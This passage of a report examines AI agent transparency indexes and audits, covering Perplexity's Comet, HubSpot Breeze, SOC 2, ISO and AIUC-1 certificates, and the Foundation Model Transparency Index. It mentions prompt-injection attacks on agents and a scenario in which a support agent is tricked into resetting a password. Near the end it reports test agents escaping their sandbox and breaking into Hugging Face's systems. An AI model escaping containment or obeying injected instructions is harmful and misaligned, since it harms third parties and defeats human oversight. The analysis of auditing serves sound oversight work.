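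Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September in a similar dispute. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had written in its launch announcement that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right, since a system can store a password that its model never reads, but a researcher who recorded only Meta's statement could easily miss that distinction.

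### The privacy switch

On 27 November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity over the browsing history switch. They allege that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they turned the switch off, even if they never opened the assistant. Infobae reports that, according to the complaint, Perplexity installs at least three extensions in Comet and updates them without any user action. The extensions allegedly send the address each time a page loads, with two identifiers that can link it to an account and a device. The plaintiffs think the purpose is to prepare suggested questions for the assistant's side panel.

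A full web address can reveal private information. If someone searches an online pharmacy for a medicine, for example, the address often contains the medicine's name. One plaintiff used Comet for banking and the other to research child custody proceedings.

These are allegations by plaintiffs seeking $5,000 per violation under a California law. IBTimes UK stresses that no court or independent technical investigation has confirmed them, and that the complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity used the addresses for profiles, advertising or training. Sostav's *Perplexity обвинили в сборе истории просмотров пользователей браузера Comet* reports that Perplexity says it takes privacy seriously, is reviewing the claims and will answer them in court.

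An outside tester could check the main allegation in a day or two. The tester would visit the same 50 pages under four conditions, with the switch on or off and the assistant opened or left closed, and add a different random word to each address. A tool on the test computer that decrypts outgoing traffic would show whether any of those words went to Perplexity. None should be sent when the switch is off and the assistant is closed. Repeating the visits in plain Chromium would check the plaintiffs' claim that the underlying software doesn't send such copies. The test wouldn't show what Perplexity does with any addresses it receives, because that evidence is on the company's servers.

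### What a record based on documents would contain

The table compares what an annotator could have recorded from Perplexity's own publications with what outsiders reported.

| Subject | Record based on Perplexity's publications | What outsiders added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawlers | Two published names; an argument that agents acting for users need not obey robots.txt | Cloudflare reported crawling under undeclared names |
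| Comet's identity | The same two names, neither of which Comet's browser visits appear to use | TollBit found that Comet's visits looked like Chrome's |
| Prompt injection | Research on detecting attacks; no test results for Comet | Brave and LayerX demonstrated attacks |
| Browsing history | A switch, with a statement that data stay on the device by default | Plaintiffs allege that Comet sends addresses with the switch off |

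In the first three rows, an annotator could have copied every document correctly and still given readers an incomplete picture of Perplexity's products. The same may be true of the fourth row, or the switch may work as described.

The Index does better than this because its annotators also used outside reports. Its case study covers Cloudflare's experiment and both prompt injection reports. But an index that runs no tests can include only test results that others published before the cutoff, and it needs a suitable field for them. The 2025 Index links to each product's privacy policy but has no field for what data an agent sends to its developer, so the only obvious place for a confirmed finding about the switch would be under known incidents.

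### What testing costs

Checking one setting in one browser takes a day or two, but an index needs comparable results for many products. At two days per test for each agent, running ten tests on 30 agents would take one person 600 working days, or more than two years. Automated tools such as the fuzzing platform could reduce this considerably, but someone would still have to adapt them to each browser and check what counts as a failure.

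Testers also take on legal risks. Amazon has told Muse users that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates its Conditions of Use. If the user is the one accessing the store, as the Ninth Circuit held, then a researcher who sends Comet there could be breaching Amazon's terms. Cloudflare avoided this problem by testing how Perplexity and ChatGPT responded to rules it controlled. The same approach works for testing identification, robots.txt and prompt injection, but not how an agent behaves in a real shop with a real customer account.

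The results can also go out of date quickly. According to the complaint, one plaintiff installed Comet and turned off the switch in February 2026. Since Perplexity updates the extensions automatically, a test in December might not show what they sent in February. If a tester saved the browser, its extensions and the recorded traffic, others could at least check the original finding. But the part of the assistant that runs on Perplexity's servers could change without leaving a trace on the user's computer.

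### Why many incidents can mean more scrutiny

Comet's record looks bad beside that of a browser agent with no reported incidents, but simple arithmetic shows how far scrutiny alone can distort such a comparison. If a product has N flaws and outsiders find and publish each one with probability p, the expected number of reports is

R = N × p.

If researchers find 60% of the ten flaws in one browser and 10% of the 30 flaws in an obscure rival, the first will have about six reports and the rival about three, even though the rival has three times as many flaws.

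Comet has attracted unusual attention. Staufer and colleagues chose it for their case study partly because of public interest in it. Those who have examined it or Perplexity's crawlers include a rival browser maker, security companies, a business that serves publishers, the largest online retailer in the United States and a law firm that brings class actions. Most stood to gain from finding faults, and few would have had much reason to examine a little-used browser.

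Scrutiny doesn't excuse the flaws that Brave and LayerX demonstrated, and Comet could still be worse than its rivals. To find out, someone would have to run the same tests on several browser agents for the same amount of time and publish all the results, including those for agents that passed.

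## Enterprise agents: HubSpot Breeze and what compliance certificates show

Enterprise agents have the highest share of blank safety fields in the Index, at 66%, yet their makers publish a lot about audits. HubSpot, which sells software for sales, marketing and customer support, is typical. It offers compliance certificates, a penetration test and a public trust centre as assurance for its Breeze Agents. A company that wants one of these agents to answer its customers has to work out how much of that evidence applies to the agent it plans to build.

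### How a customer builds a Breeze agent

In autumn 2025, HubSpot launched more than 20 new Breeze agents and assistants, along with a studio and a marketplace where customers can find and customise them (HubSpot, 2025). According to *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on the software review site G2, the Customer Agent uses a company's help pages and customer records to answer questions, and it also checks orders, resets passwords and hands cases over to staff. It works by email, chat, WhatsApp and Messenger. Another agent looks up potential buyers and contacts them.

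Suppose an online shoe shop wants an agent to handle support requests. Staufer and colleagues explain that HubSpot's customers fill in a prompt template that HubSpot has written, so they don't need to write code. An employee at the shop describes the task, connects the help pages and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default. At this stage the Index puts Breeze at L1 to L3, because the employee makes or shares most of the decisions.

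The shop can then set a trigger, such as a new support ticket or a change in a customer's record. From then on the agent starts by itself, and in background workflows it can act without approval. The Index rates this as L5. The agent now works at night with nobody watching because an employee changed a few settings, not because the model improved. The Index found no documented way to stop such an agent.

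Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's focus on internal databases and company tools as a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world. This is only partly convincing, because the Customer Agent writes to the shop's customers and the agent for finding buyers writes to strangers. If an agent promises a discount that doesn't exist, the message reaches the recipient before any employee reads it.

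### Who controls the model, the platform and the configuration

OpenAI trains the models that Breeze uses. HubSpot selects the model automatically, writes the templates, runs the software and decides which tools exist. The shop supplies the instructions and documents and sets the triggers, permissions and approvals, but it can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business user. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with their agents, and licensing terms may limit how much of that activity it can see.

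This division makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose a stranger writes to the support agent, claims to be a customer who has lost access to her email, and gets the agent to reset the customer's password. OpenAI's model failed to detect the lie. HubSpot's platform let the agent reset a password based on a chat message. The shop had turned off approval for resets. Any of the three companies could have prevented the mistake, and each can reasonably blame the other two.

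Enterprise platforms also generally leave it to their customer, here the shop, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The shop may not know it has this duty, in which case people may not be told.

### One record for many agents

A public record of Breeze can't describe the shop's agent because HubSpot's customers build so many different agents. If a platform let customers turn approval on or off separately for each of ten actions, they could choose from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations before writing any instructions or connecting any documents.

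The Index records the most capable agent a customer can readily configure, so its entry for Breeze describes the L5 version. A buyer can use the entry as a rough upper limit on autonomy, but the most autonomous configuration isn't always the most dangerous. An agent that drafts replies for approval but can read every customer's file could leak more data than an unattended one that only updates delivery dates.

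Tests of a single configuration may not show how an agent performs in others. G2 gave the Customer Agent 50 standard tasks and reports that it passed 18.5 of them on average, with 69% policy compliance. Tasks missing from a run counted as failures. These figures describe the agent as G2 set it up, and a shop with better help pages might get better results. Only the shop could publish an accurate description of its own agent, including its triggers, tools and approval settings, and it has little reason to.

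### Certificates, a penetration test and a trust centre

Staufer and colleagues list SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA as examples of HubSpot's compliance certifications, but these are different kinds of evidence. SOC 2 is a report by an outside auditor, while GDPR and HIPAA are laws on personal data in Europe and health data in the United States. HIPAA has no official certificate, and a claim of GDPR compliance is usually the company's own.

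In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system. The Index records that the security firm Packetlabs tested Breeze but that HubSpot provides no method or results. Packetlabs has published a case study of its work for HubSpot, which may describe a different test. That test covered HubSpot's entire infrastructure. The testers assumed that an attacker had already taken over a device such as a laptop, and investigated what data the attacker could reach from there and which defences would stop the attack. A test like this is valuable to the shop, whose customer records are on HubSpot's servers, but it wouldn't show whether the support agent obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email.

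Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, may contain a more relevant result. It states that Packetlabs confirmed that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection in Breeze. This is hard to reconcile with the Index, which found no published results. Either the findings became available after the annotators looked, or one of the two accounts is wrong. If Adversa AI is right, the shop should keep approval switched on for any action that a stranger's message could trigger.

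HubSpot's trust centre has a page for *Breeze Agents* with a diagram of how data flow through the model and a list of security controls. Two of the controls are that the model provider retains no data and that nobody uses customer data to train third-party models. HubSpot maps each control to parts of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to two lists from OWASP, a software security group. A mapping shows which risk a control is supposed to address, but not that anyone tested the control. The two controls above concern what happens to the shop's data, and neither would stop the agent from resetting the wrong password.

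Salesforce documents its rival product, Agentforce, in a similar way. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), updated in November, attests that a test took place and describes what it covered. Salesforce states that the document contains no details of vulnerabilities or findings, and refers readers to its SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how it manages and resolves them. A buyer who reads that report may still not learn which flaws the testers found in Agentforce. The Index found that Agentforce provides optional guardrails but little information on built-in ones.

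Microsoft is one of the four companies that Staufer and colleagues credit with the most consistent safety reporting, and the Index links its agents to a company-wide Responsible AI Standard. But Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, has the same gap between platform and product. A customer designs an agent on a visual canvas, and the finished agent can run on a trigger with no human involvement. A buyer can't learn from the company-wide standard which approvals that customer kept.

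### What SOC 2 and ISO audits examine

The audits that enterprise vendors cite most often have different subjects and cover different lengths of time.

| Audit | What the assessor examines | Time covered | What outsiders usually see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether controls are suitably designed | One date | A badge or a sentence on a website |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether controls also worked in practice | A period, often 3 to 12 months | A badge or a sentence on a website |
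| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security | Three years, with regular surveillance audits | A certificate and its scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI systems | Three years, with regular surveillance audits | A certificate and its scope |

SOC 2 audits use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every audit covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Suppose a vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to its agent software. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and that the vendor has a sensible way to enforce it. For a Type II report, the auditor might also pick 25 changes from the past six months and check that each one was approved. If two approvals are missing, the report lists them as exceptions.

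A vendor can therefore have a SOC 2 report that contains unfavorable findings. The auditor may even give a qualified opinion, meaning that some of the criteria were not met. A buyer can't learn this from the words "SOC 2" on a website and needs to read the report itself. Vendors normally provide it only under a confidentiality agreement, since the AICPA intends it for readers who know the service. Some vendors also publish a SOC 3 report, a short version without the detailed tests.

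SOC 2 reports show how responsibility for controls is divided. If the vendor leaves a supplier's controls out of the audit, the report names the supplier's service and explains that the auditor didn't examine it. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. If HubSpot's report treated OpenAI this way and left approval settings to customers, it would cover only the middle of the three layers in the password example, and the shop would have to read the report to find this out.

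An ISO/IEC 27001 assessor checks whether a company identifies the risks to its information, chooses controls, assigns responsibility and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI, with requirements such as assessing a system's impact on people. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification company, describes a first visit to review documents and plan, a second for the main audit, and surveillance visits after certification. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the auditors' competence.

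An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask an agent's maker for its assessment of prompt injection, the name of the person responsible and the minutes of the last review. The auditor wouldn't normally test the agent by attacking it. A company could pass with an agent that sometimes obeys hidden instructions if it had assessed the risk and recorded its reasons for accepting it.

In all four cases, the audited company chooses and pays the assessor. Outside oversight limits the harm this can do. National accreditation bodies check the firms that issue ISO certificates, and SOC 2 auditors are accountants who can lose their licences.

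### Should the Index count compliance audits?

Staufer and colleagues record compliance standards in a field about the company. Their field for third-party testing covers only tests of the agent and explicitly excludes general compliance audits. They found compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents, but documented third-party testing for only three. If a standard such as SOC 2 counted as testing, the number of tested agents could rise to 25 or more, and buyers could no longer tell an agent that outsiders had tested with attacks from one whose maker had only undergone a compliance audit.

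These audits could still reasonably be given more weight, because a Type II auditor sees internal records over several months, which no outside tester of an agent can. Many of the controls also limit the damage an agent can cause. If the support agent follows instructions in a malicious email, the harm depends on which records it can open, whether the platform keeps one customer's data apart from another's, and whether anyone reads the logs. An auditor may have checked all of these. For an agent that works inside company databases, these controls could matter as much as the model's refusal rate.

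The better solution is to keep the two fields separate and record more in the compliance field. The Claude Code entry, for instance, lists several standards by name. Readers could learn much more if the annotators added whether the audit covered the agent, what period it covered and whether the report was public. Vendors may not publish all of this, but "None found" would still be informative.

### AIUC-1, a certificate written for agents

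AIUC-1 is a standard meant to fill the gap between audits of companies and tests of agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. In an interview with the law firm Orrick, *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), founder Rune Kvist says the company wanted a standard precise enough for an auditor to apply. Fortune (2025) reports that he compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2.

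LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* restates the 49 requirements in the version of January 2026.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and privacy | 7 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 9 | Restrict the agent to actions that fit its purpose |
| Safety | 12 | Let people intervene when outputs are harmful |
| Reliability | 4 | Block unauthorised tool calls |
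| Accountability | 15 | Log the agent's actions |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyberattacks |

Several of these requirements cover what the shop needs to know and can't find in HubSpot's certificates. One requires outsiders to test whether the agent's tool calls take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its remit. In myctrl.tools' copy of this requirement, *Third-party testing of tool calls*, the testing is mandatory at least every three months. The expected evidence is a report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of any repairs. The shop would learn more about the password problem from such a report on its own kind of agent than from all the documents in HubSpot's trust centre.

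Only six of the 49 requirements call for outside testing, however. The rest cover policies, safeguards, plans and records. The testing requirements specify how often most tests must be run but set no maximum failure rate. Two certified agents could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist attacks, and the certificate alone wouldn't show which was better.

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), published by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes the process. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps, helps the vendor close them and tests the agents with prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and other attacks. Finally, Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agents meet the standard. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

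Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes how the certificate works, though Mindgard sells testing services to companies that want it. The automated tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios. Many are variants of the same attack, so the number is weak evidence of how well they fit a particular agent. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to pass new tests every quarter to keep it. AIUC has published no procedure for handling failures. A vendor that updated its agent weekly would release about 13 versions between quarterly tests.

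Mindgard names one certified company, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents and isn't in the Index. It also describes Cisco and JPMorgan Chase as early participants. Cisco contributed technical advice and JPMorgan Chase helped develop the standard, but neither role means that the company has a certified agent. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, lists HubSpot and Salesforce as members too. If so, both have a say in a standard that their own agents might one day have to meet.

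The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, runs a public register of companies. Since June 2026, companies already listed there have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark if they are certified. This makes it easier to check that a vendor's certificate is real, but a buyer still needs the test report to learn how the agent performed.

### Who sets AIUC-1 and who pays

The security executive Lenny Zeltser offers the most detailed independent criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so each vendor can decide for itself what counts as one and which products to submit. HubSpot could in principle certify a support agent with approval switched on, and a customer could then switch it off. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the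 latest quarterly test as well as the certificate.

He also warns that vendors can meet some requirements on safety and society with documents alone. The list of requirements supports his warning on society, where a vendor has to implement and document safeguards but no outsider has to test them. The problem is smaller for safety, since three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests.

His other objections concern auditors' financial incentives. As with SOC 2, the vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. He writes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC reports, and that the same pressure could affect AIUC-1 as more firms offer the service. BSI and Sensiba have joined Schellman in this market. BSI advertises audits of a company's policies and processes against the standard as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and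 Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation.

Unlike the firms that issue ISO certificates, these auditors get their accreditation from the standard's author. AIUC also runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser considers the closest precedent to be the credit rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Schellman responds to part of this criticism by stressing that it only assesses its clients and never advises them. But AIUC, by its own account, helps vendors fix their agents before it tests them.

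AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because claims on certified agents would cost them money. Kvist told Fortune that vendors who pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. People with no stake in AIUC-1 also support the idea. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers of the most advanced models pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

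That argument depends on whose money is at risk. According to Mindgard, press reports indicate that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It prices and sells policies for a partner, which pays the claims, and it earns a commission that may include a bonus when claims are low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy covering a poorly secured agent has a $100,000 premium and $130,000 in expected claims, and that AIUC's commission is 15%. The insurer keeps $85,000 of the premium and expects to lose $45,000, while AIUC earns $15,000 and gives up at most a bonus. AIUC therefore gains on this one policy by certifying an agent that it should have failed.

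The incentive improves over several years, because an insurer that kept losing money would demand stricter tests or end the partnership. The insurer's claims data is therefore the best evidence of whether the certificate works. If certified agents caused fewer losses than similar uncertified agents, buyers could give AIUC-1 considerable weight. There can't yet be much data to compare, because the standard launched only in 2025 and so few certificates are known.

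## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: developers report on themselves

Researchers wrote every entry in the AI Agent Index and asked companies only for corrections. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, asks developers to write the first draft of their own entries. The index has 100 questions about a company's flagship model, such as how much data went into it and who tested it for risks. Each sufficient answer earns one point.

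### Three editions

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on public information that the team had found, and let the companies contest their scores. The average was 37 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the questions but asked developers to answer them. Of the 19 developers contacted, 14 wrote reports, and the average rose to 58.

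Much of that rise came from the new method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in the second edition gave previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators (the Index's questions) each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information earned roughly half their points.

Wan and colleagues changed most of the 100 indicators for the third edition. Of these, 55 are new, 36 come from modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and nine are unchanged. The team contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write a report. One that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public documents to write reports for six others they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten, including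 Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score.

Companies had four weeks to write their reports, or up to six on request. Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. If each researcher awarded points at the same rate as in the final results, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.78. This agreement is better evidence of consistent scoring than the AI Agent Index's review, which was not independent.

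All 13 companies, including those that had not written their own reports, received their scored reports and had a week to send a first response. On average, they clarified or corrected 18.9 answers and gained 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average score. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company that doesn't respond can therefore score much lower than one with the same practices that does.

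| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| First draft | Index team | Companies | Seven by companies, six by the Index team |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, nine of them unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The 2025 scores range from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM. The Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still lists the December 2025 edition as its latest. Wan and colleagues also published that edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

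### One question from wording to score

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired the data for its model. The scoring guide lists seven possibilities: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from the developer's own products, licensed data, data that people create or label, data that other models generate, and anything else. It also gives a sample answer, in which a developer names three methods it used and two it did not.

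Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which lists the training data as publicly available information, information accessed through partners, and information from users and human trainers. The scorers gave this answer a 0 because it didn't make clear exactly how OpenAI obtained the data. "Publicly available" could mean that OpenAI downloaded an existing dataset, crawled the web or did both. The answer also doesn't mention data generated by other models, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI used any.

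In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names four methods of acquiring data (public datasets, crawling, licensing and generating data with models) and receives the point. Its answer is more precise than OpenAI's and follows the wording of the sample answer. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the examples. A shared format makes reports easier to compare, but the examples also show companies what kind of answer earns a point.

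The scorers judge answers on completeness, not truth. IBM, for instance, states that it acquired no new human-generated data, which earns it points on three indicators covering the sources of such data, the instructions given to the workers who produce it, and those workers' pay and conditions. Yet IBM lists Scale among the companies that license data to it, and Scale AI appears in the scoring guide as a possible source of new human-generated data. Both of IBM's answers could be correct if it licensed existing data. The scorers don't address this apparent conflict in their published reasons.

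### Why the average fell by 17 points

Most of the fall between 2024 and 2025 comes from the team scoring a different set of companies. The two reports and the website give enough figures to separate the groups.

| Group | Companies | Average change, 2024 to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone scored | 14, then 13 | −17 |
| Scored in both years | 9 | −5 to −6 |
| Wrote their own report in both years | 7 | −1 to −2 |

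The last two rows give ranges because Stanford CRFM says only that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than ten points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5, and several companies that had scored well in 2024 dropped out. Together these changes account for about two-thirds of the fall in the average score.

The new indicators could explain some or all of the remaining five or six points, or could even have hidden a larger decline. Wan and colleagues name them as a possible cause but don't estimate their effect. The best way to estimate it would be to score the 2025 reports on the old questions wherever the answers allow it.

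The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the losses clearly reflect less disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed that information in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, so Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) has a fair headline for most of them, but the 17-point drop in the average is a poor measure of the decline.

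Stanford HAI also writes that the industry is "withholding" key information. The word is better justified here than in the University of Cambridge's press release on the AI Agent Index, because some companies admit to withholding information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary. Google said that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods.

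### Companies and models, or products

The two indexes both aim to make AI companies more open, but they record different things.

| | AI Agent Index, 2025 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | 30 products | 13 companies, each with one flagship model |
| Result | Descriptions in 45 fields | A score out of 100, with the answers behind it |
| Participation | 23% replied to draft entries | 30% of companies contacted wrote a report |
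| New information | Corrections from confidential letters | Answers that companies write for publication |
| Room for self-serving answers | Companies' existing documents | The same, plus answers written to earn points |

The Transparency Index's entry for OpenAI covers o3, so it contains nothing on how ChatGPT Agent asks for approval. Only one of the 100 indicators is specifically about agents, and it concerns the protocols a model supports for connecting agents to other software. No indicator covers approval steps or emergency stops.

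A model's transparency score can be a poor guide to how well the developer documents its agents. IBM's Granite model has the highest score in the Transparency Index's history, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop agents on IBM's watsonx platform. A company can document its training data thoroughly and still disclose little about the software it builds around the model.

The indexes' results also seem to conflict on business software. Wan and colleagues found that the four developers selling mainly to businesses score more than twice as high on average as those selling to both businesses and consumers. In the AI Agent Index, however, enterprise agents have the highest share of blank safety fields. One explanation is that business customers ask model suppliers about copyright and data, which the Transparency Index covers in detail, but ask agent vendors for compliance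 certificates.

A score makes it easy to rank companies and put pressure on those at the bottom, but it gives every indicator the same weight. A company earns one point for disclosing how much water it used in training and one for naming the outside organisations it hired to test for risks. Two companies with 40 points may have few answers in common, so a customer still has to read the individual answers. The AI Agent Index's descriptions take longer to compare, but they avoid assigning points to features such as an emergency stop.

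### Does self-reporting cost accuracy?

Self-reporting improves coverage. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, against 25 for the six whose reports the team wrote. Part of this gap arises because more open companies were more willing to take part. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or released code. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the total. The rest probably comes largely from information that was hard or impossible for outsiders to find.

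Researchers miss a good deal even when information is public. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent and the human team search separately for answers on the six companies, then compared the results. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the humans on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, while the humans found more on eight. The agent also returned material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant.

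This result makes it more plausible that 11% of the AI Agent Index's blank safety fields are mistakes, which would be enough to overturn the claim that most safety fields are blank. But the two percentages aren't equivalent, because more information on an indicator doesn't always fill a blank.

Self-reporting can make a record less truthful, depending on the question asked. Companies write their own public documents too, but they have an extra reason to describe themselves favorably when a report earns them points. A good question can limit this by requiring an answer specific enough for outsiders to find contradictions.

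IBM's figures for computing power are an example. The company reports that it trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 12 trillion tokens, using 5.66 × 10²³ calculations. A common rule of thumb for models of this kind is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 5.76 × 10²³.

The estimate is within 2% of IBM's figure, which is for Granite 3.0, although the Index lists Granite 3.3 as the flagship model. A company could invent numbers that fit together, but a careless answer would probably have failed this check. Checking IBM's statement that it acquired no new human-generated data would require access to its contracts and training files, because no similar calculation can test it.

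A company's own report can also settle whether information is public, while "None found" in the AI Agent Index can't. Amazon acknowledges for 33 indicators that it does not publicly disclose an answer, so readers know there is no public answer to find, though they still don't learn what Amazon does.

### Criticism of transparency scores

Casper and colleagues decided against scoring partly because it can reward perfunctory answers. Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave points for such answers, including useless ones like stating that a language model can perform "text generation". They have since made the questions stricter, and a company now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

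Some points remain easy to earn. A company can get the point for payment terms on licensed data by stating that a contract forbids it to disclose them, as IBM does for one supplier. The researchers defend this type of rule by arguing that some developers lack information or aren't free to share it, and that readers benefit from knowing which developers have it. That is reasonable, but a score of 95 doesn't mean that outsiders have 95 useful facts.

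The scorers can be lenient too. One indicator requires that a third party, financially independent of the developer, have direct access to the training data. The team accepted Schellman, which had access for IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Companies normally pay their own certifiers, so Schellman's financial independence is doubtful.

CRFM and its parent institute also have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores. The reports are public, so readers can judge the scoring for themselves.

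One company told the team that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers are all such companies. Other companies object on security grounds. Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs, but say a company can disclose what their indicator on model theft requires with little or no loss of security. They point out that Anthropic and Google answered that question, though both cite security elsewhere.

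A more basic objection is that developers earn points for disclosure, however safe or unsafe their models are. A developer earns the risk evaluation point by testing for risks before release and publishing the results. IBM's model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven types of harm, where higher is better, but IBM would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2. Wan and colleagues describe transparency as a means to other goals. They don't claim that the total measures safety, and customers who treat it as a safety rating are misusing it.

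### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess safety itself. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, combines public information with a survey of companies. Experts then grade the results, including Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is information sharing.

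| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Every company has a higher grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which supports the objection that openness and safety are different achievements. Experts can also lower a company's grade for weakening its safety policy, while the company can keep its Transparency Index points if it publishes the weaker version. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies have weakened key safety commitments.

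Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, and a C+ begins at 2.3 on the US scale the institute uses.

The survey has the same weakness as any self-report. For an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies on whether outsiders had tested a model before its release. OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes and three independent organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company preferred not to name its testers, so outsiders cannot ask those testers what access they had or what they found.

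## Auditors with inside access: the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that coordinated on an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had let these three outside researchers work on its premises and read its records, so the case shows what auditors can learn beyond what is in public documents.

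The agents were being tested and were not deployed products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that they lacked the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic reviews it uses in production, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Codex or ChatGPT Work would misbehave in a customer's account. Ordinary tests have a similar limitation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, who says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

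The lessons about auditing do apply to deployed agents. An auditor with inside access would also work from logs the company supplied, have too many to read, and have to find out what was missing.

### Who set the questions

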